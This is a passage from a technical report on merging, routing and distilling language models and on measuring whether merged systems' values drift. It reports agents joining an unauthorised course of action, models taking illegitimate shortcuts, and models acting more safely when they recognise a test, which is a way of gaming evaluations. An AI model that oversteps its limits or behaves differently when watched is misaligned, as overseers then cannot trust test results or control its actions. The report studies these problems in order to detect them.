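Yang and colleagues conclude that the deeper ways of combining models, which act on next-word scores or weights, are more robust, while routers suffered most. Averaging next-word scores across six models limits each one's influence, and the method's average score over all ten datasets didn't fall. Greedy soup is robust because it adds a model's weights only if they improve performance. But averages over many tests can hide serious damage. With the same malicious model, the DARE with TIES merge's score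 fell from 0.518 to 0.145 on a test of reasoning about graphs.

In further tests of a router and a debate, Yang and colleagues added more malicious members. Five malicious members cut the CocoNot score by 88%. Members that were malicious in the same way did more damage than those that were malicious in different ways. This would be expected if agents conform to the majority, because agents that push in the same direction can form one.

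When an outside model scored each member's first answer and excluded the weakest, groups recovered about 95% of their original performance on average. In one debate, the malicious member had lowered the CocoNot score from 0.298 to 0.200, and this kind of screening raised it to 0.365. That is higher than the original score, presumably because one of the original five members had been lowering it.

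### Compromise, dominance or something new

The answer format limits which of these outcomes an experiment can show. Groups that had to choose between two opposing opinions or two words could not compromise, so they could only agree on one side or stay divided. ValueFlow's scale from 0 to 10 allows intermediate positions, and its agents usually moved part of the way towards the answers they read. The answer format may therefore explain some of the apparent difference between groups that compromise and groups that follow a leader.

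A group averages its members' positions most reliably when a fixed rule combines them, as with next-word scores. In a discussion, one member's position can become the group's if that member rarely revises it, or if members speak in turn and tend to copy. De Marzo's formula suggests that large groups may instead follow whichever side starts with enough members, even if every member mildly prefers the other side.

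There is weaker evidence that groups adopt positions none of their members held. Flint and colleagues showed groups choosing a word that their members had initially disfavoured, but both words were available from the start. Some mixed teams did worse at a task than either uniform team, but that doesn't mean they were pursuing a different goal. None of these experiments shows members with different goals agreeing on a goal that none of them had, and most couldn't have shown this because the options were fixed in advance.

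If the shop had its sales and protective assistants discuss the kettle, it would be most useful to know who speaks first, who can revise and who writes the final reply. An engineer can test the effect of order by running the same discussion twice with the speakers reversed. If the recommendation changes, a single run in either order is weak evidence of how the group weighs sales against protection.

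## What deployed combined systems show

Some companies have released combined systems to the public and described how they built them. These systems are far larger than most of those in the experiments, and people use them for real work. But the companies combined models to gain skill, so their published scores mostly measure skill. Nearly all of these scores come from the companies' own tests.

### Command A, a merge built for businesses

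Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a 111-billion-parameter model built largely by averaging weights. Cohere first trained a general model to follow instructions. It then trained six copies of that model as experts in code, safety, maths, multilingual work, answering from retrieved documents, and general tasks with long texts. It merged the six, trained six new experts from the result with reinforcement learning, and merged those too.

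Both merges were weighted averages, and engineers found the merge coefficients by trial. SLERP and task vectors gave no significant improvement over weighted averaging. A larger share for one expert usually raised the scores in its own field, but Cohere found the effect on other fields much harder to predict. The engineers therefore also built merges that each left out one expert. If scores in the other fields rose, the missing expert had been interfering with them. Even small inconsistencies in style or formatting between the experts' training examples could cause this interference.

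To keep the experts compatible, Cohere added a small amount of material from other fields to each one's training, a milder version of the 70/30 mix that Kim and colleagues tested. It also found that the strongest maths models sometimes made the merged model worse overall, and concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than how good each one was. Part of the compromise therefore happened while the experts were still in training, and comparing the merged model with the finished experts can't reveal that part.

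Merging lowered the experts' performance by 1.8% on average. Most scores stayed within 2.5% of the best expert's, and some improved. Merging preserved document retrieval and general skills best and code worst. Even large changes to the coefficients moved a field's scores by only 2% or 3%. In the DeepSeek merges behind Chimera, by contrast, the reasoning habit switched abruptly near an equal mix.

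The 1.8% probably understates the loss. Cohere chose the coefficients by testing candidate merges on the same metrics it used to report the loss. The percentage is also relative to an expert's whole score, and the shared starting model may already have had much of that score. For example, if the starting model scores 80 and the expert 85, a merged score of 83.5 is 1.8% below the expert's but loses 30% of what the expert's training added.

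Cohere trained the merged model further before releasing it. A little fine-tuning brought many of its scores up to or above the experts' level. The company then "polished" the model by training it on answers that its reward model rated highly and on preferences between answers. In blind comparisons with GPT-4o, judged by humans, a version from before polishing had a win rate of 43.2% on general requests and 30.0% on code. After polishing, the rates were 50.4% and 46.8%.

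Cohere also says that polishing did more than any other step to make the model respond safely and helpfully. The released model gave safe answers to 70.4% of prompts designed to draw out harmful content, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the safety expert's training survived the merge, because the polishing came afterwards.

Command A also has two standards of conduct, and the system prompt selects between them. In contextual mode it may discuss sensitive subjects and produce sexual content, while in strict mode it avoids those subjects and profanity altogether. The shop could handle its sales and protective behaviours the same way if it trained the assistant to tell when each applies, as with the long-answer and short-answer models.

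Cohere remarks that evaluating merged models takes much more resources than merging them. Every candidate merge has to answer test questions, and the company used about 500 metrics to guide its work on the final model, so testing was the bottleneck. A company with this constraint has a reason to measure only what it plans to improve, and could easily miss a change in the model's values.

### One student with several teachers

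The Chinese company Xiaomi combined its specialists by distillation instead. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 309 billion parameters that learned from teachers in fields including maths, coding, web search and safety. Most of the teachers, like Cohere's experts, started as copies of one general model. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, set out the procedure, which repeats four steps:

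1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The training software sends the answer to the teacher for that prompt's field. The teacher writes nothing, but calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token the student chose.
3. Each token gets a score, the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's.
4. The software adjusts the student's weights so that tokens with positive scores become more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

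Suppose the student is answering the kettle question and gives the word "recommend" a probability of 0.5. If the protective assistant is the teacher and gives the word a probability of 0.1, the score is ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, and the student becomes less likely to recommend the warranty. If the sales assistant is the teacher and gives it 0.9, the score is about +0.6.

The student gets corrections to its own answers, including in situations it reaches only through its mistakes. In older forms of distillation, it copied the teachers' answers. Xiaomi can also add a reward for a correct final result, which may let the student outperform its teacher.

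### When the teachers disagree

In the Xiaomi reports, each prompt goes to one teacher, chosen by the prompt's field. Two teachers never score the same answer, so the reports give no rule for disagreements between teachers. Whoever labels the kettle question as "sales" or "customer protection" therefore decides which assistant's values the student will learn on it. A harmful request for code raises the same problem because it could go to the coding teacher or the safety teacher.

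*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models outside Xiaomi that now use the method. It notes that most versions still pick the teacher by a field label, but describes an exception, H-OPD, which combines a text-only teacher with one that handles images and uses the teachers' confidence to decide between them at each token.

Suppose each kettle prompt went to a randomly chosen teacher and the recommendation were a single choice. The training loss would then be lowest when the student's log-odds were the average of the two teachers' log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the teachers recommended the warranty 90% and 10% of the time, the student would recommend it 50% of the time. But if their rates were 98% and 30%, the student's would be about 82%, whereas a student that copied equal numbers of their written answers would reach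 64%. The more certain teacher has more influence, although its certainty is no evidence that its values are better.

Correct labels don't guarantee equal influence either. *Open-MOPD* (2026) trained a small model on perfectly labelled prompts, and the model still learned some fields much better than others. The training added up the loss over tokens, so a field's influence depended on how much text it produced. With equal numbers of prompts, a sales assistant whose answers averaged 300 tokens would have three times the influence of a protective one whose answers averaged 100. Xiaomi's published formulas divide each answer's total loss by its length, which should reduce this imbalance.

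### What the student kept

According to Xiaomi's abstract, the method lets the student "perfectly master teacher expertise", but Xiaomi's own results, some of which are in the table, are more mixed. On the last two tests in the table, the best teacher was the student itself before distillation.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (HMMT) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
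| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Finding facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Difficult chat prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student outscored its maths teacher but closed less than a third of the gap to its web search teacher. The fall in creative writing is the most relevant result here. No teacher was better at it than the student already was, so the student could probably at best have kept its score, but the score fell by 3.9 points. Training in the other fields may have changed how the model writes. The outcome rewards or chance could also explain the fall, and Xiaomi doesn't separate these causes.

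None of the twelve tests in Xiaomi's before-and-after comparison measures refusals or harmful answers, even though one of the teacher models specialised in safety. The comparison therefore can't show whether the student model retained that teacher's safety behaviour.

The next generation of the model, MiMo-V2.5, has a deliberate safeguard against drift. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), its teachers include a frozen copy of the student, used for prompts where the other teachers would push the student into unfamiliar territory. The model card for Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* again lists safety among the teachers' fields. The abstract of Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) presents larger-scale reinforcement learning as the central method and doesn't mention distillation.

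Ma and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on a smaller Qwen model, with teachers for maths, instruction following and software engineering. They measured how much of each teacher's gain over the starting model the combined model kept, which avoids the problem with Cohere's percentage. On average, distillation kept 94% of the gains, training on all three fields at once 88%, task arithmetic 86% and plain averaging 33%. On the software test, the starting model scored 35.8, the teacher 51.2 and the plain average 39.6. Plain averaging therefore kept only about a quarter of the teacher's gain, even though its score was 77% of the teacher's.

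Most of these researchers work at Xiaomi, and other results are more favorable to merging. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports that merging its own specialists, which handle both images and text, closed 67% of the gap between the base model and the teachers. It also cites a study in which weight merging recovered most of the gains and carefully tuned distillation from fixed answers matched the newer method.

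### Teachers from another family

Xiaomi's approach depends heavily on teachers that resemble the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the maths teacher with a larger Qwen model that was better at maths but had a different training history, the student scored 51.6% on the 2026 AIME, a maths competition. It had scored 54.5% before any distillation and 65.3% with the original teacher. In a variant that compared the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each step, the student's score fell below 1%. The stronger teacher assigned low probability to much of the student's writing, so training mostly penalised the student without showing it a better answer that it could produce.

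The main version got worse at maths, but not at software or instruction following. The 64-token variant got worse at instruction following as well.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible remedy, Δ-MOPD, which resembles the task vector. It calculates how training changed a teacher's scores for each token and adds only that change to the student's original scores. The student then learns what the teacher learned without having to copy the rest of the teacher's style.

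Command A and MiMo are limited evidence about merging separate AI systems because of the difficulty with an outside teacher. In both cases, one company planned the combination from the start and mostly trained the components from a shared model. Two assistants that different companies had trained for opposed purposes would have neither the planning nor the shared model.

### One name for several models

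OpenAI's GPT-5, launched on 7 August 2025, combined models without changing their weights. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes it as a family of systems, each of which could include models that reason before answering and models that don't, with a router choosing between them. GPT-5 was therefore designed to switch customers between models under one product name.

Many users soon complained that the personality had changed. The Independent reported that people on Reddit and other forums found GPT-5 less friendly or not warm enough. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) described customers mourning models that had served as their therapists, friends and romantic partners. OpenAI let users switch back to GPT-4o, the older model many missed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said an update would make GPT-5 warmer but "not as annoying (to most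 users) as GPT-4o".

These complaints are weak evidence about routing, because OpenAI changed several things on the same day. TechRound reported that GPT-5 replaced eight earlier models in ChatGPT and arrived with four optional personalities. A user who found the product colder might have disliked the new models, the router's choice between them, or the loss of a familiar model. The demand for GPT-4o points to the loss of a familiar model, since the router could not send requests to a model that OpenAI had removed.

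No control group of users kept the old models behind a new router or got the new models without one. The people who complained online may also have differed from those who stayed silent. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. This made it possible to give the old and new models identical prompts, which would have distinguished the effects of changing the model from those of changing the router much better than the complaints could.

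### Instances that were already running

Cohere and Xiaomi combined their models before release, when the component models had no customers or notes from earlier conversations. OpenAI's router chose between models without joining them. So none of these products shows what happens when two working assistants with separate memories or instructions become one. The closest evidence is still the experiment in which models took over another agent's investment record.

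In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined a single unauthorised course of action. The evaluation organisation METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents remained separate, like those in the experiments on conformity, so the incident shows instances converging and dividing, not merging.

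## Detecting divergence from behaviour

Cohere and Xiaomi compared their combined models with the components mainly on skills. The same kind of comparison can reveal a change in values if the prompts force a choice between them, and it works on any system that answers prompts, whether or not the tester can see its weights. An engineer could run it in five steps:

1. Choose the target before testing, such as the average of the components, the behaviour of one of them or an independent rule.
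2. Collect prompts that resemble the system's real work and run them through every component. If the merge acts on weights, include the base model too.
3. Find the prompts on which the components disagree, and put far more of them in the test than real use would produce. Keep some prompts on which they agree.
4. Run the chosen prompts through the components and the merged system several times, with the same settings throughout.
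5. Compare the merged system with the target, one trait at a time.

The third step matters because conflicts like the one over the kettle can be rare. If they occur in 2 of every 100 conversations, running both assistants on 10,000 old customer questions should produce about 200. The engineer then has to weight the results by how often conflicts occur to estimate everyday behaviour. If the merged assistant misses the target in 60% of conflicts and 1% of other conversations, it misses it in about 2.2% of all conversations.

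The components have to answer again in the fourth step because their answers vary from run to run. Some disagreements in the first run will be due to chance, so reusing those answers would exaggerate the gap between the components.

Kaplan gives a reason to score traits separately. In a preliminary test of seven dispositions in deliberately altered models, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight shifted clearly, but the overall score did not change.

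### Where the merged system sits between its components

To put different traits on one scale, the engineer can calculate the merged system's position between components A and B:

position = (merged − A) / (B − A)

A position of 0 means the merged system scores the same as A, and 1 means it scores the same as B. The table applies the formula to the plain average of the harm-grading and refusing models that Choudhary and colleagues trained.

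| Measure | Grading model (A) | Refusing model (B) | Merged model | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm graded correctly | 77.0% | 0.8% | 12.7% | 0.84 |
| Attacks refused | 0.8% | 88.0% | 81.1% | 0.92 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0% | 73.8% | 81.0% | 0.73 |

For grading, the position is (12.7 − 77.0) / (0.8 − 77.0), or about 0.84. All three positions are well above the merge coefficient of 0.5, so the coefficient is a poor guide to how much each component influences behaviour.

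A position below 0 or above 1 means that the merged system's behaviour falls outside the range between its two components. The merge that used DARE with TIES answered 72.9% of harmless requests, which puts it at 1.03, just past the refusing model. The difference is only 0.9 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. Positions also become meaningless when the components barely differ. If A scores 50%, B scores 52% and the merged system scores 55%, its position is 2.5, although it is only three points from B. Anyone who reports positions should therefore report the scores too.

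A merged model can also have an intermediate position without being a compromise between its components. After Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing model on less data, the merge that used DARE with TIES refused requests about as often as the original Gemma. Its positions of 0.37 on attacks refused and 0.25 on harmless requests answered could still be mistaken for a blend of the two components.

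### Averages that hide changed answers

Two systems can have the same score and succeed on different questions. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not to Interfere*, therefore measured consistency, the share of items a component got right that the merged model also gets right:

consistency = 100 × (items both got right) / (items the component got right)

Researchers merged five specialist versions of Llama 3.1 8B with AdaMerging, which adjusts the merge coefficients to make the merged model's predictions more confident. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions such as length limits, the merged model got right only 25.7% of the items that the instruction-following specialist had got right. This share rose to 78.7% when, before merging, the researchers trained each specialist to keep its predictions on its own task and match the base model's predictions on the other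 tasks.

Across the five merging methods and five tasks in the study, adaptation raised consistency in 20 of 25 comparisons and lowered it in four. The specialists adapted on the test questions, without the answers, so the gains might be smaller on new questions.

The repaired model scored 60.1% on average, against the specialist's 60.8%. But if it kept 78.7% of the specialist's successes, it lost successes on about 13% of all items and gained about as many on others, so roughly a quarter of the results changed. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which could be measured by comparing repeated runs of the specialist.

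Even when a value question has no right answer, engineers can count how often the merged system makes the same choice as each component. When the components disagree on a yes-or-no question, the merged system must match one of them. If a merged shop assistant matches its sales component on half the disputed items and its protection component on the other half, it might be choosing between them at random, or it might match the sales component on every cheap item and the protection component on every expensive one.

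### Telling a difference from noise

Suppose the sales assistant recommends the warranty in 425 of 500 conversations and the merged assistant does so in 440 of 500. A two-sample test estimates how often chance would produce a gap this large if the two systems behaved identically. One version pools the 1,000 answers, shuffles them into two groups of 500, records the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. About a fifth of the shuffles would produce a gap of at least three percentage points, so the result is weak evidence of a difference.

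A formula gives a similar answer. With 500 prompts per system and rates near 85%, the standard error of the difference, which is its typical size from chance alone, is

√(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 500) = 0.023, or about 2.3 percentage points

The scores of two identical systems would differ by more than about 4.4 points only one time in 20. Halving the error requires four times as many prompts. An error of 2.3 points in the merged system's score shifts its position between the components by only 0.03 if they are 80 points apart, but by 0.46 if they are five points apart.

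Comparing answers prompt by prompt is often much more sensitive. If both assistants answered the same 500 prompts, the merged one might have switched to recommending the warranty on 20 and away from it on 5. The gap is still three points, but its standard error is only about one point. Chance alone should produce about as many switches in each direction, so 20 against 5 is fairly strong evidence of a real change.

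Paraphrases can make a test look larger than it is. Kaplan wrote six versions of each of 30 questions about self-interest and treated the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as independent units. He cites Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Kaplan also found that most of the noise came from the tested model, not the model judging its answers, so adding questions helped more than improving the judge.

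An engineer who tests 50 traits, each with a 1 in 20 risk of a false alarm, should expect two or three false alarms even if nothing changed. An engineer who finds no difference should also report how large a change the test could have missed.

### Fitting utilities to choices

The idealised agents in theories of merging have utility functions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed how to estimate something similar for a language model. They described two outcomes, asked which the model preferred, and asked again with the order reversed. They did this for 23 models, choosing pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, and fitted a utility to each outcome.

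Their method treats each utility as a bell curve with a mean *μ* and a spread *σ*. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

*P* = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*(*x*)² + *σ*(*y*)²) )

where Φ converts a distance on a standard bell curve into a probability. Suppose a merged assistant's mean utility is 1.0 for selling the warranty and 0.4 for saving the customer £15, each with a spread of 0.6. The formula predicts that it will choose the sale 76% of the time.

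Fitting utilities over the same set of outcomes for both components and the merged system would show which priorities changed. As with the idealised agents, the engineer has to put the utilities on a common scale before comparing them, or compare the predicted choices instead.

A model may also prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a cycle that no ranking can describe. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and found that the chance of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models.

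Cyclic preferences could signal that a merge has left a conflict unresolved. Suppose the sales assistant prefers pushing the warranty to describing it neutrally, and describing it neutrally to warning against it, while the protective assistant has the reverse ranking. If the merged assistant follows a randomly chosen parent in each of the three pairwise comparisons, there are eight equally likely sets of answers. Two of them are cycles, so it would produce a cycle 25% of the time. It would produce none if it always followed one parent or had settled on a fixed compromise.

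A model that answers at random also produces cycles 25% of the time, so a high rate could mean confusion instead of conflict. Conflict is more likely if the components produced few cycles and the merged system produces many only where the components disagreed. The engineer should count cycles in single runs, because averaging repeated answers first would turn the cycles into ties. This use of cycles is untested, as Mazeika and colleagues studied single models.

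### Catching a system that switches

A system that picks one component for a whole conversation and follows it consistently won't produce cycles within that conversation, but repeated sampling can still detect the divergence. The engineer could write ten paraphrases of the kettle question and ask each one 20 times in fresh conversations. If the merged assistant recommends the warranty half the time whatever the wording, most paraphrases should get between 6 and 14 recommendations. Counts near 0 for some wordings and near 20 for others would show that something in the wording determines which behaviour appears. The engineer could then vary one feature at a time, such as formality or spelling.

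If the counts all stay near 10, the assistant might be switching at random or giving mild advice that a yes-or-no count can't capture. Sorting the replies into pushing, mild advice and warning would help distinguish the two. Suppose the sales assistant pushes in 90% of replies and warns in 10%, and the protective assistant does the reverse. A merged assistant that switched evenly between these behaviours would push in 50% of replies and warn in 50%. One that gave mild advice in 80% of replies, and pushed or warned in 10% each, would be compromising between them.

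Total variation distance, which Ramesh and colleagues used to compare their models' predictions, measures this difference. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, and ranges from 0 when the sets are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. The assistant that compromises is 0.8 away from the even mixture of its parents, while one that switches between them would be close to 0.

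### When the framing changes the answer

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their fitted utilities stayed stable when they changed the language, punctuation, wording or option labels, or put unrelated software logs before the question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, argue that these checks left out the most important variable, the task the model is doing. They asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 50, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

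The broad rankings were similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rates at which models traded one outcome against another varied even more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that spread would appear even if context had no effect, because five noisy estimates would still differ.

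The team's companion test on rankings of countries compared the effect of context with noise. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the randomness of the output. Asking the question with no context gave some of the most unusual rankings, so it was far from neutral. An engineer testing the shop's assistants should therefore put the choices inside sales conversations, because a questionnaire could find differences that disappear in those conversations or miss ones that appear only there.

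Asking models for numbers instead of choices is no more reliable. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether models' answers in dollars fit one stable scale and concludes that they do not.

Even stable choices may not predict how well a model works for the outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose winner would get an outcome funded. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, a rate indistinguishable from chance.

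The models could have done better work, since the work they produced after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. Consequences also had some effect. When the prize would fund something plainly harmful, the models' work beat work done for no stated cause in only 40.5% of comparisons. Fitted utilities are therefore reasonable evidence of what a merged system will choose, but poor evidence of how hard it will work for the result.

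### Untested situations and biased judges

No set of test prompts covers every situation. If a merged assistant never lies about a price in 500 independent conversations, its true rate of lying could still be as high as about 0.6%, and that figure applies only to conversations like the ones tested. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat prompts made a misaligned model look safe in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A merged system that will carry out tasks therefore needs to be tested on them.

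Many of these measurements use a language model to judge the answers, and judges have biases. Zhou and Ackerman hid the experimental condition from their judges, showed each pair of answers in both orders and took the majority vote of three. Kaplan argues that a judge's bias should cancel out when the same judge rates a model before and after a change, but this holds only if the bias affects both sets of answers equally. If a merge makes answers longer and the judge favours long answers, the merged model will score better on values only because its answers are longer. The obvious check is to have people read a sample of the answers, including the ones that changed.

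### Models that recognise a test

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026) compared six models' behaviour in an OpenAI safety test of whether they heed warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

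Models' performance seems to have depended more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they noticed it was a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed its purpose correctly and 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were being evaluated, performance didn't change significantly. Telling them the right purpose or a wrong one shifted performance substantially in opposite directions, which is better evidence that beliefs about the purpose affect performance than the correlation with guesses. The test matched real cases only approximately.

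Other tests may make models look safer than they are. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, compared with 39% of other episodes. Suspicion may not explain the difference, since the most obvious hazards may also look most like tests. Because test results can be wrong in either direction, an engineer can't correct them by adding a fixed margin.

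Some recent models behave very differently when given a hint that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one task. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit with OpenAI's finding that the supposed purpose matters most.

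The hint widened the measured gap between the two versions from 23 points to 46. If the components of a merge differed in this way, the merged system's position between them would depend on how artificial the test looked.

A model can recognise a test without saying so, so counting how often it mentions tests can miss this awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests in 12.5% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5%, but spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Asking can also miss awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that a question can reveal one model's awareness well but do little better than chance on another, so the same question could work on a component and fail on the merged system.

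Anthropic also checks a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts showed the model treating the situation as a test in a way linked to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how this changed behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

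A comparison can still be valid when the systems detect that they are being tested. In Kaplan's study, drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests. To check a particular merge, an engineer can run the same prompts three times: unchanged, with a line stating the test's real purpose, and with a line stating a false purpose. If the added lines shift the answers of the merged system and its components by different amounts, the positions measured in the test are unlikely to hold in real use.

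## Detecting divergence from inside the model

A behavioural test can find only the changes that its prompts bring out. If a merged assistant frightens customers only when they mention a child, and no test prompt mentions one, the test will miss this behaviour. An engineer who has the weights can also look at how the network processes text. At each layer, the network encodes the text it has received as a long list of numbers, called activations. These can differ between a merged model and its components even on prompts that they all answer the same way.

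### Warnings from the weights

The checks that need the least compute compare the lengths of the parents' task vectors, the angle between them and how often their signs conflict. These checks are useful only before a merge, because once the engineer has chosen a formula, the parents' weights largely determine the merged weights.

*DisTaC* (2025) tested how the length of task vectors affects merging, using eight image classifiers with the same base. Training one classifier with a learning rate ten times higher made its task vector much longer, and every merging method then did worse, by up to 14%. The paper argues mathematically that this happens because the merged model ends up behaving like the model with the long vector.

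*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests two warning levels for the cosine similarity between the parents' changes. Above 0.7, adding the changes tends to exaggerate what they share. Below −0.2, the changes cancel enough to reduce accuracy on at least one task. These levels are rules of thumb at best, because the paper's results come from a simulator and pilot runs.

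Choudhary and colleagues merged harm-grading and refusing models whose task vectors were almost at right angles, so the models would have passed this check on angle. A check on length would have flagged them, although unequal length didn't fully explain the lost grading ability. Tang and colleagues list another conflict that the angle can miss, in which one parent's changes disturb the network's activations on the other parent's inputs even though the two sets of changes are nearly perpendicular.

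Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, measured how much such checks can predict. They fine-tuned image classifiers for 20 tasks and merged all 190 possible pairs with five methods. For each pair they calculated 28 measures, including the angle between the task vectors and the ratio of their lengths. They then fitted a weighted sum of the measures to predict the merged model's accuracy, and tested it on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting.

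No measure predicted accuracy well enough alone. The combined predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.45 to 0.70, accounting for between a fifth and a half of the variation. The most consistent signal was gradient alignment, which measures whether further training on the two tasks would push the weights in similar directions. Some measures that predicted success under one merging method predicted failure under another, so an engineer can't reuse one method's warning threshold for another.

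Image classifiers have no values that a merge could change, and these checks don't measure what a task vector contains. Two vectors could have the same lengths and the same angle between them whether their models had learned honesty or flattery. The checks are worth running because they take almost no compute, but they can only identify merges that need more testing.

### Reading information with probes

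A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. To build one, researchers run labelled text through the model, record the activations and fit a weighted sum of them that separates the labels. If the probe works on new text, the activations contain that information.

Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, compared merged models with their parents. They merged the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B with the maths version, and separately with the coding version, using five methods for each pair. They tested every model on five standard benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, and trained linear probes on its last layer for more than 160 tasks covering word structure, sentence structure, meaning, reasoning and discourse.

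The benchmarks and probes gave different results. On the benchmarks, the better merges usually scored between their parents, but on hard maths problems they matched neither parent. TIES and DARE with TIES often did worse than both parents. But probing often recovered more information about word and sentence structure from a merged model than from either parent, and this was true of nearly every merge with the maths model. Probe results correlated best with benchmark scores for word and sentence structure, but even those correlations were only 0.14 to 0.33.

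These results cover one layer in one family of models, and the probes tested what the models encode about language, not values. An engineer could apply the same method to values by labelling old conversations according to whether the warranty was worth its price, then training a probe on each assistant. Running the protective assistant's probe, unchanged, on the merged assistant would also help. A new probe trained on the merged assistant shows only that the information is present in the layer, while the old probe shows whether it is still stored in the same form.

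### Measuring a persona along a direction

Many traits seem to correspond roughly to directions in a model's activations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues developed a way to find such directions, which they call persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the process starts from a plain description of a trait and runs automatically from there. It produces one group of replies that show the trait and another that don't, then subtracts the second group's average activations from the first's.

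To see how the measurement works, imagine a layer with only two activations. When an assistant pushes a sale, they average (5, 2), and when it describes the product plainly, they average (1, −1). The persona vector for pushing is the difference, (4, 3), which has a length of 5. Dividing by the length gives (0.8, 0.6), and the projection of any activations (*x*, *y*) on this direction is

projection = 0.8*x* + 0.6*y*

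The average projection is therefore 5.2 for pushing and 0.2 for plain description. If the merged assistant's activations average (3, 1), its projection is 3.0, slightly more than halfway from plain description to pushing. An engineer could calculate these projections for both components and the merged model, then apply the position formula used for behavioural scores.

A direction found in one component may not mean the same thing in the merged network, so the engineer should extract it again from the merged model and check that the two directions are similar. The engineer should also run the same text through all three models. If each assistant reads its own replies instead, a pushy assistant's activations will score as pushy partly because the text is pushy, and the measurement will mostly repeat the behavioural test.

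In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader direction that measures how far a model is from its usual persona. They had three models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies that a judge model found to express the role. They then subtracted the average across roles from the average for the model's normal replies. The result is the assistant axis, with the normal persona near one end and ghosts and bards towards the other.

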